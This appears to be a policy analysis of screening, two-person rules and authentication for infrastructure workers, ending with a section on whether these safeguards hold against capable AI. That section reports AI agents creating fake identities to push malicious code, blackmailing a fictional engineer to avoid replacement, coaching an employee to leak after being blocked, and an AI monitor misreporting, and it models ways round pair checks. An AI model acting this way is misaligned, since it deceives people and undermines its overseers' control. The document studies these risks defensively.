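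Nuclear forces avoid most of this conflict by doing the slow work in advance. Blair and colleagues estimate that land-based missile crews need two to seven minutes to arm, target and fire, which is possible partly because the codes are already in the safe. A grid operator could likewise issue codes to each utility's control room and include one with every emergency instruction, so that two people could check the code in seconds. The operator would have to replace the codes regularly, limit access to people who needed them and rehearse their use. It would also need a backup procedure in case a control room could not find its codes, and a forger might imitate that procedure instead.

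## What would it cost to screen whole infrastructure workforces?

At current government prices, it would cost about $7 billion to investigate every American who works in electricity, water and data centres to the standard of a Top Secret clearance. Investigating only the people in the 3,000 most dangerous posts would cost about $90 million. Adding a second person to every shift at those posts would cost far more, about $1.3 billion a year in wages.

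### How many people there are

No single official count covers all three industries. A reasonable working figure is 1.2 million people, assuming round numbers of 400,000 in electric power, 300,000 at water and sewage utilities and 500,000 in data centres. The data centre figure is the least certain, because labour statistics count everyone at firms that process data or host websites, and many of those employees never enter a data centre.

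Far fewer people operate the equipment. About 43,700 Americans controlled power plants and the grid in 2025, including 8,600 dispatchers and 5,200 reactor operators, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*. Another 131,000 people operated water and wastewater systems, according to the bureau's *Water and Wastewater Treatment Plant and System Operators*. Line crews, substation technicians and the engineers who keep data centres powered and cooled can also do serious damage. Allowing 125,000 for them brings the total with critical access to about 300,000.

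There seems to be no count of the infrastructure workers who could cause serious harm alone. A dispatcher in a regional control centre can affect millions of customers, while the operator of a village waterworks can affect a few hundred. For the narrowest scope, suppose that 3,000 posts at the most dangerous sites must be staffed day and night. Each post needs 8,760 hours of cover a year. One worker provides about 1,800 hours after holidays, sickness and training, so each post needs about five people, or about 15,000 in total.

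### What the government charges

DCSA (2025) set these prices from 1 October 2026:

- $455 for a Tier 3 investigation, the kind used for a Secret clearance;
- $5,890 for a Tier 5 investigation, the kind used for Top Secret;
- $83.40 a year for continuous vetting.

Tier 5 costs so much more because it includes interviews as well as record checks. Agencies that order items individually pay $12 for a credit check and $424 for an interview with an acquaintance of the person being screened.

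| Scope | People | Tier 3, once | Tier 5, once | Continuous vetting, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,200,000 | $546 million | $7.1 billion | $100 million |
| Staff with critical access | 300,000 | $137 million | $1.8 billion | $25 million |
| The 3,000 most dangerous posts | 15,000 | $6.8 million | $88 million | $1.3 million |

A Tier 5 investigation looks affordable for the 15,000. The sabotage at Doel cost about $200 million, so preventing one such outage would cover the program's initial cost. But the Doel saboteur was apparently someone the plant had already approved, and nobody knows how many outages better screening would prevent.

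The true costs would be higher than those in the table. DCSA charges another $1,056 for a Tier 3 case that needs an in-depth interview, and $990 for any case that needs inquiries abroad. Its planned replacement for Tier 3 includes these extras and costs $845, which would raise the price of covering everyone to about $1 billion. None of these prices includes the drug tests, psychological assessments and supervisors' time that a program like the PRP requires.

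The price of investigations may also rise. It went up 10 percent for fiscal 2026, after six years of level or falling rates, according to NIH's *For Administrators*. DCSA had expected to add another 10 percent for 2027 but found enough savings to avoid it.

Screening new staff adds a recurring cost. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 3,400 openings a year among the 43,700 power operator jobs, or about 8 percent of them. At that rate, Tier 5 investigations of new people in the 3,000 posts would cost about $7 million a year.

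### How long it would take

Between April and June 2026, investigations took an average of 57 days for moderate-risk positions and 82 days for high-risk ones, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The goals are 15 and 45 days. ClearanceJobs reports that the whole process for a Top Secret clearance took an average of 243 days, including 126 days for officials to decide the case after the investigation.

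DCSA's backlog grew from 98,000 cases in January to more than 152,000 by June, according to the Performance Accountability Council, although a chart in the council's main report for the same quarter shows 121,000. Screening 1.2 million more people at once would add about eight times the higher figure to the backlog, while screening 15,000 would add about a tenth of it. GAO has found that agencies miss their time goals in nearly every phase of the clearance process, so a large new program would probably start late and slow down existing ones.

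The federal government lets about 80 percent of the people it vets start work after a preliminary check. A utility could do the same, but people would then be working in its control room before their investigations were finished.

### The price of a second person

At the median wage for power operators, $50.52 an hour, a second person at one round-the-clock post costs:

24 × 365 × $50.52 ≈ $443,000 a year

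If benefits and payroll taxes add 40 percent to wages, the second person costs about $620,000 a year. Tier 5 investigations of the five people who already share the post cost $29,450 once, and continuous vetting costs $417 a year. The second person's annual wages alone are about 15 times the price of the investigations.

Wages for all 3,000 posts come to $1.3 billion a year. Employers would also have to find 15,000 more qualified people, equal to about a third of the country's power operators, and operators typically need several years of training. Doubling the number of power and water operators everywhere would cost roughly $12.5 billion a year in wages.

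Many employers could spend much less. Where two operators already share a control room, requiring both to approve a few dangerous commands needs no extra staff. A remote approver who covers ten sites costs about $44,000 per site in wages but can't see what workers do by hand.

Small water utilities are the least able to pair people. According to the American Public Works Association, more than half of American water and wastewater utilities have one or two employees, and about 85 percent have three or fewer. Keeping a second person on duty day and night would require five new employees, more than most of these utilities have now. They could share a remote approver with neighbouring utilities, but they could not staff a no-lone zone.

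### Earlier attempts to extend screening

The American government screens a very large workforce cheaply through its transport worker card. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress required the card for anyone who enters the secure areas of ports and ships without an escort. The Transportation Security Administration checks each applicant's criminal record, immigration status and possible links to terrorism. Workers pay roughly $125 for a card that lasts five years, and well over a million people have enrolled.

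The card's effect on security is much less clear. In 2011 congressional auditors reported that undercover investigators had obtained genuine cards by fraud and entered ports with counterfeit ones. A background check doesn't protect a site if the guards can't tell who has passed it. The auditors also found that the government had not assessed whether the program made ports safer.

Under the program for high-risk chemical plants, the plants verified the identity, criminal record and right to work of people with access to restricted areas, and the government compared their names with its terrorist watch list. CISA, which ran the program, said that plants had been submitting about 9,000 names a month before the program's authority lapsed in 2023. Plants could continue their own checks after that, but the government no longer compared the names with the list. Even before the lapse, the government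 could use the list to identify only people it already suspected, so a bribed technician with a clean record would have passed.

The biosecurity case is the closest to a proposal for a new PRP. After the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had mailed the anthrax letters, the government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity how to make laboratory staff more reliable. In NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), the board advised against a formal national reliability program for people who work with dangerous pathogens. It gave three main reasons:

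- The government had already tightened its rules after 2001. Everyone with access needed a federal check of criminal records and terrorist links, and the FBI had begun repeating some checks about every six months.
- There was little evidence that the PRP's additional tests could identify a dangerous insider. The board wanted staff who were emotionally stable and hard to coerce, but found no objective way to turn test results into a judgement of reliability.
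- A burdensome program could drive talented researchers into other fields or other countries, and the country would then be less prepared for an epidemic or a biological attack.

The board noted that fewer than 1 percent of applicants failed the federal check, and took this as a sign that laboratories were already screening out unsuitable people. The low figure could equally mean that the check was too crude to find them. The board also wrote its advice without a briefing on how the anthrax suspect had kept his access, and before an expert panel reported that, in its view, his medical history should have disqualified him.

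Some of the board's reasoning applies only to biology, such as its point that a terrorist could obtain most dangerous pathogens from nature without an insider. But the weak evidence for psychological tests and credit checks is just as much of a problem at a power plant.

Imperiale reported in *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* that the scientists the board consulted also generally did not support the two-person rule. The board's follow-up report still discussed the rule and video monitoring as practices that could be useful at individual laboratories, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility*.

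In 2012 the government singled out the most dangerous pathogens and required laboratories to assess people before giving them access to these, and to keep observing them afterwards. Other listed pathogens stayed under the lighter rules. This was close to the board's suggestion that the government shorten its list or divide it by risk.

### Limits that money does not remove

A larger program flags more innocent people. A test that wrongly flagged only 1 percent of honest workers would flag about 12,000 of the 1.2 million. At the recent federal rate of 1.13 new alerts per hundred people each quarter, continuous vetting would add about 13,600 alerts to handle each quarter for the whole workforce, but only about 170 for the 15,000. DCSA already has trouble reaching some of the people who trigger alerts, according to ExecutiveGov.

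American employment law restricts several of the PRP's methods. Some states limit employers' use of credit reports, federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, and disability law restricts medical questions. Unions can often demand to negotiate over new tests for existing staff. Public employers also face constitutional limits on searches, which courts have applied to drug tests. These limits matter most in the water industry, where about three-quarters of operators worked for local government in 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Congress could override some of these rules for critical posts, but doing so for every clerk at a water company would be harder to justify.

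Removing people would also worsen staff shortages. Commanders decertified about 3 percent of people in the PRP in 1990. If power companies removed operators at the same rate, they would lose about 1,300 a year, on top of the 3,400 openings they already expect. The real number might well be lower, since many of the PRP's removals involved drug use and its members were mostly young servicemen. But some experienced operators would resign rather than accept the program, and tired, understaffed crews are also dangerous.

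Contractors are easy to overlook, but a program limited to utilities' own employees would not have covered Vitek Boden or Rambler Gallo, who both gained their access through contractors. Line crews who arrive from other states within days of a hurricane cannot wait two months for an investigation, so utilities would have to escort them or accept another company's screening. The nuclear industry's shared records are a good model for the second option.

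The scarcest resource may be managers who know their staff. People consulted by the biosecurity board repeatedly said that engaged local leadership was the best protection against insiders. This is professional opinion rather than a measured result, but it fits the cases in which colleagues had noticed warning signs. If one certifying official can know about 100 people well, 15,000 workers need 150 officials and 1.2 million need 12,000. Without them, a mass program would become a set of record checks. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) noted that people accused or convicted in several major espionage and terrorism cases had already passed screening.

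### Covering a few posts strictly

These limits favour a strict program for a few thousand posts. It would cost less than $100 million in its first year, excluding second operators, cause fewer false accusations, and leave managers time to observe the people in those posts. Congress could also justify intrusive checks more easily for someone who can black out a region than for someone who reads meters.

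One objection to screening only some posts is that an adversary would turn to the others. Covering 15,000 of the 300,000 people with critical access leaves out 95 percent, and a published list of protected posts would reveal which posts were not protected. If someone in an unlisted post could do just as much damage, strict screening of the listed posts would achieve very little.

But displacement still helps if the remaining targets matter less. An adversary forced to bribe someone at a local substation instead of a regional control centre can black out fewer people. The list should therefore start with the posts whose holders could do the most harm, and whoever maintains it should look for other people who could cause the same harm in another way. If a plant screens its operators strictly but lets a software contractor change the same controls unsupervised, an adversary can still go through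 the contractor.

A light check for everyone else would narrow the gap at modest cost. DCSA charges $197 for its most basic investigation and plans to offer a simple form of continuous vetting for $40.20 per person a year. For 1.2 million people, the investigations would cost $236 million once and the vetting $48 million a year. These checks would reveal some criminal records and new arrests, but probably not a small bribe.

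Neither program would do much against an adversary who recruited many people in minor posts at once. Twenty line workers who each cut off one neighbourhood on the same evening could together do as much harm as one dispatcher, but they would not be on a list of the most dangerous posts. Against such an adversary, it would help more to limit how much of the network any one person can switch off, and to keep spare equipment for restoring it quickly, than to add posts to the list.

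## Would these safeguards hold against a capable AI?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI could get trained operators, alone or in pairs, to do something dangerous. The nearest evidence comes from easier tasks, in which AI systems have changed strangers' opinions, pressured a software reviewer to accept malicious code, threatened fictional engineers and hired shop staff. It suggests that an AI would struggle to recruit many accomplices without being reported, but might deceive honest workers before anyone saw a reason to report it.

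### Opinions and small donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI.

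The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers later coached 43 of them on the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Rise in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
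| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

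People in control rooms give many instructions aloud. An AI on the telephone could not deliver 300 words in a second, so it might lose much of its advantage. It would keep that advantage in written messages to a worker's phone at home.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

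Most of these effects faded. Among people the researchers recontacted after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to give.

Changing an opinion or giving away a few pence is very different from committing sabotage. The participants broke no rule, risked nothing and had no colleague whose job was to object. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0), and a trained operator probably knows much more about a valve than most participants knew about the policies they discussed.

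### A software reviewer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to manipulate a real person without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given several models a hacking exercise, with internet access and some of their safety filters switched off.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. A maintainer, a volunteer or employee who looks after such a project, has to approve changes. The agent researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer for approval. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the change.

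AISI ran the exercise 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21 percent for that model. That rate is unreliable because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

Like the bogus lawyer in the scheme that used deepfake chief executives, the false identities made a request from one source appear to have independent support. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that the incident led cybersecurity specialists to warn against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement. A second reviewer would help only by checking the code rather than relying on the apparent support, which the agent had invented.

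The maintainer's refusal stopped the code, but it did not alert AISI. The institute discovered the activity when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. A worker at a power company might also refuse a strange request and delete it without reporting it, leaving the adversary free to try someone else.

This case is closer to real sabotage than the persuasion experiments were, since the agent tried to get a person with authority to approve something harmful. But the maintainer could easily refuse, having no reason to trust strangers and nothing to lose by turning them down. AISI is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, according to a passage from its technical report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In some runs, a mistake in the task also led the agent to believe it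 could not succeed within the rules.

### Threats and appeals to conscience

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether 16 AI models from various developers would resort to blackmail when given roles in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read company emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) lists blackmail rates for five of the models, from 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

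Anthropic designed the test to leave the models little choice except to fail or do harm, so these rates do not predict what the models would do in ordinary use. The company has since changed its training, and its *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Some of that improvement may depend on models recognising the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of this recognition raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7 percent.

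The engineer was fictional, so the simulations show how often models made threats but not whether a threat would work. An AI agent has pressured a real person at least once. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, after he rejected its code. The agent was trying to make him change his mind.

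Lynch and colleagues also simulated an AI that appealed to an employee's conscience. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant in a fictional version of Anthropic, where it found signs that the company was about to exaggerate the safety of a new model. It raised the matter with managers, who told it to drop it. After the release it tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who was afraid of losing her job:

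1. It gave her access to evidence that she would not have found alone.
2. It listed the ways in which a person could get the information out.
3. It told her that it would not ask her to sacrifice her career, but promised every document it had if she decided to act.
4. It drafted a question for her that looked like routine scientific curiosity.
5. She posted the question where researchers at rival companies could see it.

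Another AI played Jenny, so a real employee might not have done the same. But screening and financial checks would probably miss the method the assistant used. It offered no money and made no threat, its complaint was reasonable, and it had earned the staff's trust by helping with earlier problems. An operator might respond to a similar appeal if an AI convinced her that shutting down a plant would prevent a disaster.

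The researchers could not reliably count how often models coached a person in this way, but they found that a model disclosed confidential information itself in 9 of 260 runs, or about 3 percent.

### Finding people to hire

AI agents can already find people to do physical work for them. RentAHuman, a website that lets agents hire people, opened in February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). Semafor reported that the site had more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid somebody to deliver more.

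Registrations are a poor measure of how much work people do. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for jobs on the site for two days and earned nothing.

Andon Labs is a company that tests AI systems by letting them run businesses. Its agent Luna manages a shop in San Francisco and hired two people without telling them at the outset that it was an AI, according to SFist (2026). Another of its agents advertised a job at a café, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, Fortune (2026) reports. Andon Labs legally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay.

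Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. But it had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and people at the company had to tell it to look the policy up, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. An agent that forgets its own rules would struggle to manage secret accomplices for years, although a more capable agent might not.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent which can hire people gains their physical abilities and could use them to commit crimes. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* argues more narrowly that adversaries used to find accomplices slowly, through personal networks or criminal forums, and that a marketplace where agents can hire people removes much of this effort. Corrupting an operator is a somewhat different problem, because a hired stranger has no pass to a control room, and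 an operator with one risks losing a career and perhaps going to prison.

### Screening and monitoring

Screening becomes less useful as the adversary becomes more patient, because employers investigate each worker only a few times. An AI could stay in touch with thousands of workers and wait for one of them to get divorced, fall into debt or miss a promotion. A human recruiter can do this with only a few people at a time.

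Employers also could not easily select people who resist persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants into 49 overlapping groups by demographics, politics and psychology, and found a clear AI advantage over human persuaders in 45 of them. This gives an employer no obvious type of person to look for, although the groups may not have been equally easy to persuade. Screening would still keep out people who are drunk, drugged or exhausted, who are probably easier for any adversary to mislead.

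Remote payment weakens financial monitoring. The sums that recent spies received were already too small to attract much attention, and an AI could divide its money among many workers. It could also offer something other than money, such as the sense of purpose that the assistant offered Jenny.

An AI needs computers, accounts and network connections, and the people who run these can monitor them. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the alert because the agents were on its own machines. This monitoring does not depend on a frightened or bribed worker. It fails if the AI runs where nobody is watching, or if, as at AISI, staff have not set it up to track the agents' actions in real time.

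Employers might use AI to handle the thousands of alerts that continuous vetting produces, but Lynch and colleagues found that an AI reviewer's answers can depend on how they will be used. They gave models 18 transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether that AI had complied. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt stated that a "no" would be used to train future models out of refusing, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly in 86 percent of calls. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the figure fell to 17 percent.

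Stricter instructions reduced the error rate from 86 to 7 percent, mainly because the model then often declined to answer. An AI reviewer might still excuse the same things as the AI it reviews if both come from the same developer. This would be a correlated compromise of monitor and adversary, even without any agreement between them.

### The second person

Under a two-person rule, an AI has to persuade two people instead of one. In the persuasion experiments, 48 percent of participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. If two partners decided independently, both would change their minds about 23 percent of the time with an AI and 6 to 12 percent of the time with a person. Far fewer people would agree to sabotage, but by this calculation a second person still helps against a better persuader, though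 less than against a worse one.

Partners would not be independent if the same AI talked to both. It could give both the same facts, so that if one raised a doubt, the other would already have an answer. Suppose this raised each person's chance of being compromised from 1 to 5 percent and the correlation between them from 0.1 to 0.5. The chance that both were compromised would rise from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 38. These values are guesses, but the example shows how much the two-person rule depends on keeping an adversary away from at least one partner.

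Employers can draw the second person from another organisation and keep personal phones out of the control room. An AI that had persuaded an operator at home could not then answer her doubts, or the second person's objections, when she had to act.

### Rotation and random pairing

If an employer draws pairs at random from 20 operators, a briber needs 15 accomplices to have a better than even chance that both operators on a chosen shift are accomplices. Few human recruiters could cultivate 15 people at one site, but an AI could hold all those conversations at once. Even if each of the 20 had an even chance of agreeing, though, the chance that at least 15 would agree is only about 2 percent, and anyone who refused could report the approach.

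A patient AI could instead recruit only two operators and wait for the draw to pair them, which would probably happen within a year. But both accomplices would have to stay willing and silent throughout, and in Hackenburg's experiments most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded within ten months. Regular messages might sustain the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a subject for future research.

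### Authentication

Being persuasive does not help an AI guess a secret code, so authentication should lose less of its effectiveness against an AI than any safeguard that relies on someone's judgement. It also works at any scale, because an AI that sends the same false order to 1,000 control rooms gains nothing if they all require a code it does not have.

The AI could still steal the code, or get it from somebody who holds it. If every site used the same code, one disloyal employee could compromise every site, so each site needs its own. An AI could also interfere with the software that displays orders, as the Bybit thieves did with the software that displayed approvals. The AISI incident makes this plausible, since the agent aimed to get malicious code into software that other people used.

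Authentication doesn't protect against an AI that the employer has already authorized to send instructions. The simulated assistant that coached Jenny had legitimate access to the company's messages and files. If a grid operator let a similar system issue orders to substations, those orders would carry valid codes whether or not they were sensible. Only people should therefore hold the codes for dangerous orders.

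### Duress signals

An AI that threatens a worker from a distance has less control over him than a gang with guns, because it cannot physically stop him from walking into a manager's office. But it might convince him that it can read his messages and hear his calls, and he would have no easy way to check. Employers should therefore give staff a way to signal face to face that they are being threatened, and tell them about it before they need it.

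The signal should also reach someone outside the pair, because the AI could be threatening both partners. In the Northern Bank robbery, each official would have been signalling to a colleague who was also under threat.

A hidden alarm may not help much if the AI threatens to expose a worker's secret, because the worker may fear the employer's reaction more than the blackmailer. Confidential reporting addresses that fear more directly. Threatening many people would be risky for the AI, since any of them might report it.

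### A thousand sites and fifty approaches

An adversary that can approach every site needs only one of them to fail. Suppose that 1,000 sites each depend on a single pair, and that each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, as it would if two people with a 1 percent risk each were independent. The chance that at least one site falls is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.10

With the slight correlation that raises the chance to 1 in 900, the result is:

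1 − (1 − 1/900)^1,000 ≈ 0.67

Approaching many people also gives more of them a chance to report it. If the AI approaches 50 people and each independently reports it with a probability of 10 percent, the chance that nobody reports is:

(1 − 0.10)^50 ≈ 0.005

Several of the assumptions behind the first sum could be wrong:

- **One pair per site.** A post that needs two people day and night has about five pairs. With 5,000 pairs, the chance that at least one fails rises to 39 percent at 1 in 10,000, and to more than 99 percent at 1 in 900.
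- **One failure is enough.** If the AI needed five of the 1,000 sites for a serious blackout, the chance at 1 in 900 would fall from 67 percent to about 0.6 percent.
- **Sites fail independently.** If one false message worked either everywhere or nowhere, the chance of any failure would be much lower than 67 percent, but a failure would affect every site.

The reporting rate of 10 percent is also an assumption. The Tesla employee reported an offer, but the Navy friend who learned of Jinchao Wei's Chinese contact did not report it, and nobody knows how many similar approaches go unreported. If each person had only a 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance that none of 50 people would report is 61 percent.

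People may also fail to report for a shared reason. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the approach looks too ordinary for anyone to recognise, and that otherwise each person has a 12.5 percent chance of reporting it. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 10 percent, but the chance that nobody reports rises from 0.5 percent to about 20 percent.

The two sums are really about the same campaign, because an AI that approaches 1,000 pairs has to contact 2,000 people. Suppose it approaches one pair at a time and the first report ends the campaign. If q is the chance that both members of a pair agree, and R is the chance that at least one of them reports, the chance of success before anyone reports is:

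q ÷ (q + R) × [1 − (1 − q − R)^1,000]

| Chance that each person reports | Success if pairs fail 1 time in 10,000 | Success if pairs fail 1 time in 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 34% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 0.6% |

Even a reporting rate of 1 percent reduces the AI's chance of success from 67 to 5 percent. Employers may therefore gain more by making reporting easy than by further lowering each worker's risk.

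This benefit depends on the report ending the campaign, which requires somebody to believe the report and warn the other sites. The nuclear industry, for example, has no routine way to share security incidents. The AI might also continue under another name, as the agent in the AISI incident considered doing.

An AI could also contact all 2,000 people at once, and some might act before anyone could respond to the first report. A bribe usually takes days or weeks to arrange, which leaves time for a warning. A forged order may take only minutes, and a worker who believes the order is real has no reason to report it. Reporting therefore works well against recruitment but poorly against deception, which codes and independent instruments are better suited to stop.

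### How far people can be relied on to refuse

Human refusal is plausibly a strong barrier. Most operators do not want to black out their own town, and a request to do so is hard to disguise from someone who understands the equipment. The software maintainer refused an agent that had invented several people to support it. The Tesla employee refused a large bribe, and most nurses refused to give an overdose of a drug they knew. An AI also has to reveal part of its plan with each request, and targeting more sites requires asking more people.

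These safeguards could fail even if most workers would refuse to cooperate, because an adversary can keep looking until it finds a pair with debts, a grievance or bad habits. The known refusals are also a biased sample, because workers who accept bribes do not announce it. The agents in these studies are probably weaker persuaders and planners than later ones. AISI described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several of its cases, and noted that it depended on people's vigilance, not on a technical barrier.

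Human refusal seems a stronger safeguard when an act is plainly dangerous, provided that the AI has to ask people openly and reports reach someone who can act on them. It is much weaker if the AI can make a harmful act look routine.

Both arguments assume that the AI asks for something workers ought to refuse. An AI might instead win people's open support. The staff at the San Francisco shop work for Luna lawfully and for a normal wage, so nobody had to bribe or threaten them. If an AI gave useful advice for years, managers might authorise what it recommended and operators might carry it out gladly. A two-person rule would then offer little protection, because both people would be following instructions and neither would see a reason to stop the other. The decision would lie with whoever authorised the AI, much as a missile crew's two-key rule does not protect against a bad order from the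 president.

Researchers could test part of this. Reactor operators already train on simulators, where an AI could try to persuade them to break a safety rule without endangering anyone. A useful trial would compare operators working alone, pairs in which the AI contacts only one member, and pairs in which it contacts both members separately. It should also count how many people report the AI's approach, the least certain number in the calculations above. However, the operators would know that nothing real could break, so they might agree more readily than they would at a working plant.
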